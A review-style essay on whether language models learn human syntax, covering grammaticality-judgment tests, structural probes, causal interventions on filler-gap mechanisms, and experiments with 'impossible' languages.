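Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model to rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings were almost all as expected on English parasitic gaps. On across-the-board movement they matched the expected answer for 83 percent of the English sentences but only 29 percent of the Norwegian ones. The whole study used 80 sets of sentences, and its answer key is unreliable in places. It lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical in one passage and as generally well formed in another. (English speakers accept it.)

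People find some island violations more acceptable than others. "What did she go to the shop and buy?" sounds natural, while "What does he hate art and love?" does not, although both take an object out of the second of two joined verb phrases. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) reports that language models learn this graded pattern too, and intervenes on their internal computations to find out how.

### Asking the model instead

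Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested three OpenAI models (davinci2, davinci3 and the first ChatGPT) the way linguists test people. They chose 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight phenomena such as adjective order and nested relative clauses. They asked the models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. The models answered correctly 57 percent of the time overall.

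Most of the models' errors came from accepting ungrammatical sentences. Davinci3 accepted over 95 percent of the grammatical sentences but also more than 80 percent of the ungrammatical ones. The models were also inconsistent. On average, nearly two of their ten answers to a sentence went against the majority. The 80 people who judged the same sentences were far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones and became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar.

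Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalysed the same material. They wrote a partner for each sentence that differed only in the feature at issue, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each. The models now scored at or near 100 percent on everything except deeply nested clauses, where people had scored only 47.1 percent. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

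The researchers then repeated the questions to the models with the wording people had seen, which asked for one of two letters in reply. Earlier, only the models had been free to answer in their own words.

| | davinci2 | davinci3 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, free answer | 59.0% | 55.6% | 57.0% | not tested |
| "Yes" answers, free answer | 60.0% | 89.1% | 75% | not tested |
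| Correct, same wording as people | near chance | near chance | better than people | better than people |

Davinci3 was thus close to perfect by one measure and close to guessing by another. The results can differ because a minimal pair compares the probabilities of two sentences, while a question compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a text that contains the sentence. A model can give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" and still favour "yes" when asked about either sentence, for example because "yes" is the more common reply to such questions.

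To say whether a sentence is grammatical, a model must also know what "grammatically correct" means. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, reports that models trained only to predict text cannot give explicit judgments, even though their probabilities reflect grammaticality. In his preliminary tests, models gained this ability after further training on a small set of instructions and answers that contained no grammaticality judgments. Such a small set can hardly have taught them English syntax, so it probably taught them to express what they had already learned.

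Dentella and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. If every test that works for people can be called unsuitable for models, they wrote, then nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities. But probability comparisons can also refute that claim, as the models' failures on parasitic gaps show. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, raised a better objection, that the reanalysis replaced judgments of single sentences with comparisons between two. Comparison is an easier task, but the original conclusion still does not hold, because the later models also beat people on single sentences when both got the same question.

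The inconsistent answers are partly due to settings. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 will say no about twice in ten tries. Newer models are still inconsistent. *M-GATE* (2026) asked recent models to judge sentences in several languages and ran each test three times. A model's best and worst runs in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice what chance alone would produce on 100 sentences. Most models also scored near chance, but this is weak evidence of their general ability because the researchers had selected sentences that fooled a panel of models.

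### Sentences that people get wrong

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that writes out reasoning before it answers. They told it to treat "glart" as both a noun for a group of aliens and a verb meaning "to please", then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. The first five words form a sentence with the same structure as "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" (dogs that are followed by dogs follow dogs). The sixth word makes the string ungrammatical, but the model accepted it. The model also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. When they asked it for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced a strange but grammatical one.

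In another test the model rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also three of the five grammatical ones. The answer key is disputable. One of the three was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which the textbook theory of reflexives excludes, though experiments have found that many speakers accept it. Another was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is something that can be won. Murphy and colleagues note that their sample was small and that they had no human scores for comparison.

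Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, collected human ratings for seven sentences of the same kinds, which Dentella and others had used in an earlier paper. They asked 120 people to rate the sentences from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical). They also asked GPT-4o to rate new sentences built in the same way, first with ordinary instructions and then as a professional linguist would. Four of the seven show the pattern:

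| Sentence | Critics' answer | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o "as a linguist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack | grammatical | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |
| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack | ungrammatical | 1.71 | 5 | 7 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have | ungrammatical | 4.85 | 5 | 6 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table | ungrammatical | 4.71 | 2 | 2 |

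People's average rating was on the wrong side of the midpoint for five of the seven sentences. (Goldberg and colleagues count six, but one of these averaged 3.76, just below the midpoint of 4.) People rated the complete nested sentence slightly lower than the one with a missing verb, so their low rating of the incomplete sentence does not show that they noticed the missing verb. A model that gave these answers would fail the critics' test even though it behaved much like a person.

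GPT-4o still failed on the missing verb. Acting as a linguist, it gave the faulty sentence the highest possible rating, and its explanation described the sentence as complex but correct. A human linguist would have found the error by counting the verbs. o3-mini made the same mistake even on the high reasoning setting, although time to work through the structure usually helps people with deeply nested sentences.

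Futrell and Mahowald asked newer models the "glart" question in 2026 and judged the answers from ChatGPT and Claude "linguistically excellent". Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues wanted and added that it might change if the invented verb took its subject and object in a different order from "please". Futrell and Mahowald stress that they don't endorse testing models with single prompts, and they admit they picked this one for its oddity. Their retest shows that one failure was temporary, but it didn't cover any others.

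They mainly object to the kind of task. They argue that many people would be confused by the question, and that a model may use quite different computations to answer questions about grammar than to write ordinary text. Lupyan makes the same point about his five-year-old, who speaks fluently but cannot draw a syntactic tree or say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Explicit analysis is a separate skill, which models are also acquiring. Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley reports that the linguist Gašper Beguš and his team had several versions of ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences. Beguš concluded that the most advanced models can begin to reflect on how language is organised.

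### From judgments to a grammar

Linguists cannot observe syntactic trees in people either. They infer them from judgments, and Johnsen argues that similar judgments from a model are evidence of similar structure. The argument is reasonable if the claim is modest. If a model picks the right verb across many sentences with varied words and misleading nouns between subject and verb, it must somehow distinguish the subject from the nearer nouns. But we cannot tell from the scores how it does so. Generative grammar and dependency grammar both exclude "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", so success on such tests cannot show that a model builds phrases, let alone that it builds them by Merge.

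Newer models may also have been trained on text about the test sentences. Ziv and colleagues suggest that the training text of recent ChatGPT versions could include academic papers that discuss "Who did you say that loves Sue?" A model could then judge the sentence correctly without having inferred the rule from ordinary English. To avoid this problem, Goldberg and colleagues wrote new sentences to test GPT-4o.

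Uneven scores are more informative than high ones. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys that open the cabinet" are both plural subjects, and a single rule of agreement would treat them alike. The models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* scored 90 percent after phrases like the first and 74 percent after phrases like the second. A system that follows the rule could still produce this gap if relative clauses required more time or memory than it had, just as people who know the rule make mistakes when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Ziv and colleagues reject this explanation for current models because they see no reason to think that more time or memory would change a model's behaviour.

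Filler-gap dependencies allow a more direct test of whether a model has one rule or several. Questions ("Who did the teacher like?"), fronted phrases ("The author, the teacher liked") and clefts ("It was the author that the teacher liked") look different but obey the same island constraints, and generative linguists derive all of them from Internal Merge. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) controlled what a network saw in training to test whether it would treat them as one phenomenon. The network could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but it relied on superficial properties of the input instead of a shared generalisation. But *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* intervened on the internal vectors of larger pretrained models and found mechanisms that several of these constructions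 share.

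## Is there syntactic structure inside trained models, and do they use it?

Trained language models hold much information about syntactic structure, and experiments that edit their internal vectors show that some of it affects what they write. The clearest case is the link between a displaced phrase and its gap, which models handle similarly in questions, clefts and several other constructions. The evidence does not yet favour theories based on Merge over other theories of grammar.

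Test scores alone cannot show whether a trained model contains syntactic structure or uses it. A network might choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because it has identified the subject, or because it has learned to ignore a noun that follows "to". Both methods give the right answer, and a shortcut that nobody thought of could pass any finite set of test sentences. But researchers can also read and change every number inside a network. In probing, they look for information about syntactic trees in the network's vectors. In causal intervention, they change the vectors, run the same sentence again and check whether the output changes as a grammar predicts.

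### Reading trees from vectors

Most of the early work was on probing. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the best-known method, the structural probe, in 2019. It uses dependency trees, which link words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. In "the child sleeps", one link joins "the" to "child" and another joins "child" to "sleeps", so "the" and "sleeps" are two links apart. The probe is a matrix B that transforms the model's word vectors so that squared distances match distances in the tree:

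‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between word i and word j

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's vectors for the two words. Suppose B maps "the", "child" and "sleeps" to the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squared distance is 1 for each linked pair and 1² + 1² = 2 between "the" and "sleeps", which matches their distances in the tree. Squaring the distance lets us fit any tree exactly by giving each link its own perpendicular direction.

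Researchers fit the probe's matrix B on sentences whose syntax trees are already known, and leave the language model unchanged. For a new sentence, they compute the distance between every pair of words and choose the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered about 80 percent of the correct links from BERT. Linking each word to its neighbour recovers just under half, and a probe on a recurrent network with random weights recovered about 60 percent.

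Distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other. As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) explains, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe to estimate each word's depth in the tree. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) describes a later probe that also uses the direction from one word's vector to another's, which can indicate the type of link.

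Kevin Clark, Manning and others looked at BERT's attention weights instead, also in 2019. A 2020 overview by Manning and colleagues made the results widely known. For each attention head, they checked how often a word attended most strongly to the word it was grammatically linked to. One head connected direct objects to their verbs about 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. The best head for subjects reached about 59 percent, against 46 for the best fixed-distance rule. No single head handled all relations. These heads come close to what Marcolli and colleagues call attention-detectable relations. But a high attention weight shows only where a head draws information from, and the later layers might not use that information.

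### What a probe can learn by itself

A structural probe is trained on syntactic trees, so it might learn to parse even if the language model has not. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) notes that probes differ from ordinary parsers mainly in what researchers use them for.

In 2019, Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check on probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "child" might always belong to category 17, and trained a probe to predict the labels. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words. A probe is more trustworthy if it does well on real grammar and badly on random labels. Flexible probes often did well on both, while simple linear ones showed a larger gap between the two.

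Control tasks answer the objection only in part, since a probe that memorises little can still use clues other than syntax. In "the child sleeps", the meanings of the words suggest that "child" goes with "sleeps". *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested probes on grammatical sentences made of invented words, to remove such clues. One type of probe lost about 15 points on average. Most probes still beat the simple baselines, so the vectors seem to contain some syntax, but less than the original scores suggested.

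A model might also contain syntactic information without using it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared the results with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of English minimal pairs. If models relied on the trees that probes find, those with more accurate trees should score higher on BLiMP. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5 percent of the differences in BLiMP accuracy between models, a relationship that could be due to chance.

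Individual sentences gave the same result. To choose between "are" and "is", a model needs to link the verb to its subject. The probe, in finding that link, and the model, in choosing the verb, were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60 percent of pairs, depending on the model. A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the tree. The models may still store trees in a form that the probes miss.

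### Changing the vectors

Causal experiments test whether a model uses syntactic structure. After "I know that the man liked", a model predicts an object, such as "him". After "I know who the man liked", it predicts a period, because "who" is already the object. Researchers run the model on both texts and copy part of its internal state from the "who" run into the "that" run. If the model then predicts a period after the "that" text, the copied part must carry the information that a filler ("who") still needs a gap.

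In activation patching, researchers copy the whole output of one component, such as an attention head. Distributed alignment search changes less. It learns a single direction a, a vector of length one, and changes only the part of the state that lies along it:

new state = b + ((s − b) · a) a

Here b is the state in the "that" run and s is the state in the "who" run. If b is (1, 2), s is (4, 6) and a is (1, 0), the new state is (4, 2), with its first number from s and its second from b. Real states have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

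The usual measure of the effect is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds shift. If "him" is 20 times as probable as the period before the change, and the period is 20 times as probable as "him" afterwards, the odds have shifted by a factor of 400 and the score is about 6.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, by Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald, applied this method to open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper covered seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalisation (fronted phrases, as in "Actually, the boy, the man liked"). The researchers learned a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. It had a much larger effect there than on two controls, subject-verb agreement and sentences in which a period is likely only because the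 verb takes no object. The comparison with the second control shows that the direction does not simply encode that a period is likely.

However, the transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, a distinction that the usual accounts of these constructions do not make. Transfer also tended to go from frequent constructions to rarer ones that resembled them. Relative clauses were an exception, since they were the most frequent construction but transferred little to the others.

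Like a probe, a learned direction may fit only the particular sentences used in training. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that learned directions often failed on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template. Activation patching, which needs no training, gave consistent results on both the original and the new sentences, and also pointed to a shared mechanism. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, the same three attention heads, in the eighth and tenth layers, carried information about the filler to the verb in all seven constructions.

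They then multiplied the output of these three heads by factors up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Its accuracy on most filler-gap pairs rose or stayed at the ceiling. Accuracy also improved on islands, reflexives, and agreement across an intervening phrase. The heads may therefore track hierarchical structure more generally, not only filler-gap links.

The same method found no common mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negative, a question or a conditional. The components that mattered varied across the eight contexts. This is not clearly a failure, since linguists disagree about whether one condition covers all these contexts.

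### Mechanisms tied to words and constructions

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) tests whether a model trained on less text also develops a shared mechanism. The model has GPT-2's architecture and was trained on 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by age 12. Desai and Nair learned directions from questions and from topicalisation, which children almost never hear, and tested each direction on both constructions. Scores above 8 count as strong effects and scores from 3 to 6 as moderate ones.

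| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalisation | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The network shared something between the two constructions, but each direction worked best on its own construction. Part of this difference may come from the method, because a direction that fits its training sentences too closely will transfer badly even if the underlying mechanism is general. After 10 million words, the effects were only around 3. Children show signs of understanding filler-gap links at about 18 months, after hearing far fewer words. Desai and Nair conclude that learners need language-specific biases, although the experiment shows only that this network learned more slowly.

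Islands show a similar dependence on particular words. In *Causal Drawbridges*, the preferences of 25 models correlated with people's ratings of questions like "What does he hate art and love?" at 0.54 to 0.80 across 33 pairs of joined verbs. In three of the models, the researchers learned a direction from ordinary embedded questions and applied it to the verb pairs. The direction had a larger effect on pairs where the model accepted a gap more readily. The models thus seem to have one filler-gap mechanism, which some verb pairs block more than others.

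The researchers also learned a direction that separates acceptable pairs from unacceptable ones and looked for it in unrelated text. The results suggested that models represent "and" differently when it relates two events, as in "looked down and saw", than when it only lists them. Experiments are needed to test whether people do the same. A rule that treated all joined verb phrases alike would miss this pattern, so the models' dependence on particular words matches human speakers here.

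### Moving a phrase inside a model

Each of these directions switches one property on or off. McCoy and colleagues made more complicated edits to GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, using the tensor product method that binds words to positions. They tested the model on six tasks, which included rewriting a sentence in the present tense, arithmetic, logic and code. They assumed a role for each word, such as "adjective of the object", fitted a formula to the model's vectors, and replaced the input's vectors at every layer with the formula's output. Accuracy on all six tasks stayed within 2.4 points of the unedited model's.

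They then moved words to new roles. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its code as an adjective of the subject. The model should then write "The polite economists stop the tourists". It gave the intended answer 98 percent of the time for adjectives, 89 percent for prepositional phrases and 96 percent for relative clauses. Moving a relative clause sometimes required the verb inside it to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change too. Edits that followed word order but not sentence structure mostly failed.

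This is the strongest evidence so far that a large model uses grammatical structure, but it covers one model and sentences from a small grammar, in tasks that explicitly require grammatical changes. The researchers also chose the roles. A list of roles such as "adjective of the object" is enough for these sentences, and the experiment does not show whether the model builds a nested tree to determine them.

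### Sharing across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B represent number, gender, tense and similar properties in 23 languages. They broke the vectors from each model's middle layer into features, which are directions in the vector space. Only a few features are active at a time. For a given property, up to half of the 32 most influential features were the same across languages. The same feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

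Removing the features shared by at least two languages reduced the accuracy of classifiers on Llama's vectors to 61 percent, close to guessing. The researchers had trained those classifiers, so this shows what the classifiers depend on, not necessarily what Llama uses. But changing the features while the models were translating also altered properties such as tense in the translations. The study examined properties of words, so it provides little evidence about syntactic trees.

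Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied syntax more directly in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They used four models and fifteen languages, though not every construction was available in every language. They learned a direction for subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender or filler-gap links in one language and applied it in others. All three effects transferred, and they were consistently larger than in a control that paired the same sentences with unrelated continuations such as "dog" and "run". Transfer was greater between languages with similar syntax. The sentences in different languages followed nearly the same template, so the directions might partly reflect matching words, but most of the transfer remained when the researchers tested different continuations.

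### Which grammar does the evidence favour?

Internal Merge would lead us to expect a shared mechanism for questions, clefts and topicalisation, but so would other theories that unify these constructions. The phrase structure grammar that Gerald Gazdar developed around 1980 does so without movement. It assigns a phrase with a gap to a special category, such as "sentence missing a noun phrase", and its rules pass this information down the tree to the gap. A direction that records whether a filler still needs a gap fits Gazdar's account at least as well as Chomsky's.

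Probes also provide weak evidence for choosing between syntactic theories, because researchers train them to recover a particular theory's trees. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) compared two dependency schemes. In "on the table", the first scheme makes "table" the head, while the second makes "on" the head, as generative grammar does. Probes generally recovered the first scheme's trees better, but the size of the advantage depended on the shapes of the trees, so it may show only which trees are easier for a probe to fit.

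Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tried to get around this limitation. They trained structural probes on ordinary dependency trees and then looked for distinctions that those trees leave out. Their target was the phase, a stretch of structure that, in Chomsky's recent theory, the grammar completes and then largely closes to further operations. A full clause is a phase. They measured the distance between the embedded subject and its verb in three kinds of question:

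| Question | Links between subject and verb, as intended | Average probe distance |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | Baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | Longer |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | Shorter |

All 13 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, showed this pattern in most layers. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3. Chen and Chin argue that "he" and "ate" are closer because they share a complete clause, while a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat" in the second question. They also replaced the model's vector for a verb like "expect" with the one for a verb like "think", leaving the other words unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, this swap and its reverse changed the distances as predicted, both for this pair of words and for a second pair.

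On their analysis, a phase boundary also separates "he" from "ate", so the explanation has to assume that the effect of sharing a clause outweighs the effect of the boundary, which the theory does not predict.

The difference between the second and third questions may also have a simpler explanation. The guidelines of Universal Dependencies, the scheme behind the probes' training trees, make "him" the object of "expect" in "expect him to eat". That puts "him" two links from "eat", while "he" is one link from "ate". A probe that had learned those trees would therefore produce a shorter distance in the third question, with no phases involved. Swapping "expect" for "think" could have the same effect by making the pronoun look less like an object. Chen and Chin mention this analysis, but they confirm that the distances are equal with an automatic parser that uses a different annotation scheme.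 They also leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on the differences.

Evidence for Merge would have to show structure that is binary, unordered and recursive. Dependency trees cannot test whether structure is binary. In "the third yellow house", "the", "third" and "yellow" all link directly to "house", so the tree is the same whether the phrase is flat or nested. The structural probe's trees also do not show that a model ignores order, since their links have no left or right by definition. The vectors contain plenty of information about word order, as McCoy and colleagues found at the ends of sentences.

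The evidence on recursion is mixed. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* reports that models encode the same kind of link in similar ways at different depths of the tree, as we would expect if the same operation applied at every level. But when Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald learned directions from sentences with one clause and applied them to sentences with two, the effect faded at the first verb and recovered only towards the second. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the filler "who" has to stay available throughout. Minimalists assume that it moves in steps and leaves a copy at the edge of the lower clause. The effect may have faded because the direction encoded that a gap was likely to come next, which is not true right after "said that". Some other part of the vector may have kept track of "who".

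## Can transformers learn languages that humans cannot, and does it matter?

Transformers can learn many artificial languages with rules that no human language uses, though small transformers often learn them somewhat less well than English. Chomsky and the linguist Andrea Moro think that this ability makes language models useless for explaining human language. Their argument runs:

1. Children can acquire only certain languages, whose rules refer to hierarchical structure and never just to the order or number of words.
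2. A theory of the human language faculty has to explain this restriction.
3. Language models learn languages that violate the restriction as easily as languages that obey it.
4. So language models tell us nothing about the language faculty.

Linguists call a language that humans cannot learn an impossible language. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". In the words of Quanta Magazine (2025), the complaint is that the models "learn too well".

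The argument rests partly on the claim that transformers can learn impossible languages. It also rests on two stronger claims, that transformers learn these languages as easily as real ones and that a model of human language must be unable to learn them. Experiments on transformers can test how well they learn, but the last claim depends on what people can learn.

### What people do with impossible rules

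It would be unethical to raise a child on an impossible language, so the human evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from the absence of such rules in known languages. In the best-known experiment, published in 2003, Mariacristina Musso, Moro and colleagues taught German speakers small samples of Italian or Japanese. Some of the rules were real, while others used the same vocabulary but depended on word position, such as putting the negative after the third word of every sentence. In brain scans, activity in Broca's area, a frontal-lobe region involved in language, increased during learning only for the real rules. Bolhuis and colleagues cite this result and a 2002 study of invented languages as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages.

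But Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants learned the impossible rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones. The experiment therefore suggests that the brain handles the two kinds of rule differently, not that people cannot learn the impossible ones.

Generative linguists can reply that the participants solved the invented rules as puzzles, using general reasoning. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, accepts that people may learn a counting rule in a simple experiment with other mental faculties. He thinks the important question is whether a learner handles structural rules better than counting rules, not whether it fails completely at counting.

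An earlier study tried to separate language from general reasoning. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes how researchers taught Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, both Berber, a North African language, and Epun, an invented language with elements considered impossible in human languages. Christopher, who did poorly on tests of non-verbal reasoning, could not work out an Epun rule that attached a marker to the third word of a sentence. Chomsky's theory predicts this result, but it comes from only one, unusual person.

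### A dozen altered Englishes

At first, Chomsky and Moro could cite only one experiment on neural networks. In 2020, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers had trained recurrent networks on altered English, such as English with part of each sentence reversed or with a scrambled vocabulary. The networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. This is evidence that recurrent networks can learn some unnatural languages well enough for this one task, but Mitchell and Bowers did not test transformers.

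In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) altered the text of the BabyLM Challenge in a dozen ways and trained five small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each version. The table shows what some of the alterations do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." Most of them move tokens rather than words, and GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, "books", "he" and "lf".

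| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle, the same for all sentences of equal length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reversal after a randomly placed marker, R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
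| Reversal of the whole sentence | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Singular marker (SG) four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf SG . |

The control for the shuffled languages was ordinary English. For the reversed languages, it was English with R inserted at the same random places, and for the last family, it was English with the marker right after the verb, as in "He clean SG his very messy bookshelf".

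Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The control had the lowest perplexity in every family. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then by shuffles within windows of three, five or ten tokens. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the differences among the marker languages were "quite minimal".

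Because these last differences were so small, Kallini and colleagues also measured how well the networks predicted the marker itself. The networks did this best when the marker directly followed the verb. They also learned to expect it four tokens later, though less reliably, and four words later, which was harder still. The gap between tokens and words makes sense because one attention head can always look back four tokens, but the number of tokens in four words varies.

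### What the alterations can reveal

The random shuffle cannot show whether a learner has a bias, because even a perfect learner would predict shuffled text less well than English. Ten different words can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling them at random adds almost 22 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. English word order is far more predictable. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) similarly object in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the random shuffle has no structure to learn.

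The other alterations are more informative because they are reversible. Anyone who knows the rule can restore the original sentence, so a perfect learner could give each altered sentence the same probability as the original. Its perplexity would then be the same on both languages, so any gap in a real network must come from how that network learns.

Bowers and Mitchell also dismiss the fixed shuffles, because a learner has to master a different random order for each sentence length. Only 1,275 numbers are needed to specify the orders for every length up to 50 tokens, but a network that reads from left to right has no advance information about the sentence's length, so it cannot determine which order applies. Any learner that reads word by word would have this problem, so failing at the fixed shuffles does not indicate a specifically linguistic bias.

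Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's bias is for information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close together. This fits the ranking, since shuffling whole sentences scatters related words, shuffling within short windows moves them only a little, and reversing a sentence leaves every pair of words as far apart as before. The bias matches a tendency of human languages, which also keep related words together. But Chomsky's argument concerns rules that refer to hierarchical structure, and a preference for keeping related words close is not such a rule.

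### How large is the gap?

Bowers and Mitchell say that Kallini and colleagues found two impossible languages that were harder than English and several that were almost as easy. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study, call this a mischaracterisation and reply that every altered language was harder. The published curves support their reply, since the control was easier to learn than the altered languages in every family. The count of two is also too low, because shuffling within windows raised perplexity as well, and larger windows raised it more. But Bowers and Mitchell are right that the gaps were small for the reversed languages and the marker languages, and the marker languages are the ones that test counting rules linguists consider impossible.

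The two sides also interpret the study's conclusions differently. Kallini and colleagues write that language models lack strong built-in linguistic priors (expectations about language) and still learn complex syntax, and they then ask which bias of GPT-2 matches natural language. Bowers and Mitchell attribute a stronger conclusion to them, that learners need no linguistic priors. Futrell and Mahowald describe GPT-2's bias as aligned with language, one that may or may not be specific to it.

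*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a similar set of languages, including results for much larger models. The table shows the percentage by which each alteration raised perplexity above its control, with model sizes in parameters.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
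| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Every other token first | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Reversal after a marker | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Whole sentence reversed | 1.1 | −0.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Marker four tokens after the verb | 8.1 | 0.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

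The gap for counting words was 33 percent in this GPT-2, much larger than Kallini and colleagues' description suggests, but close to 1 percent in the largest model. Only the random shuffle stayed as hard or became harder, as one would expect if its difficulty comes from the text and not the learner.

Jia and colleagues conclude that scale makes impossible languages learnable, and that their results on this point are closer to Chomsky's position than earlier results were. But besides being larger, their Llama and Qwen models had already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text before being fine-tuned on the altered versions. These models could therefore learn a rule for converting English, whereas a child, or a GPT-2 trained from scratch, has to learn the language and its odd rule together. The experiment shows that a model that knows English can adapt to a counting rule with little difficulty,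 but not that a large model would learn such a language from scratch as easily as English. Even with the advantage of knowing English, the largest model had a gap of 17 percent on the fixed shuffles.

Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) note in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?* that claims about a bias towards human languages rest largely on sample efficiency, meaning how much training a network needs. This measure is limited because two networks may need different amounts of training and still learn the same rule, or reach similar scores using different rules.

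### Reversed text

Reversed English is a doubtful example of an impossible language. The mirror image of a sentence has the same tree with the branches in the opposite order, and Merge does not specify order. Kallini and colleagues describe the reversed language as syntactically plausible, although it disrupts the way pronouns and similar words refer back to others. If a network learns reversed English as easily as English, that is no evidence that it ignores hierarchical structure.

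Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, reversed text letter by letter instead of token by token. They trained GPT-2 networks of three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, either in the normal direction or backwards. They then tested the networks on 200 pairs of abstracts, each with a real abstract and a version with its result altered, and counted a network as correct if it gave the real one the lower perplexity. The backward networks did slightly better than the forward ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The smallest networks matched human neuroscientists and the largest ones beat them.

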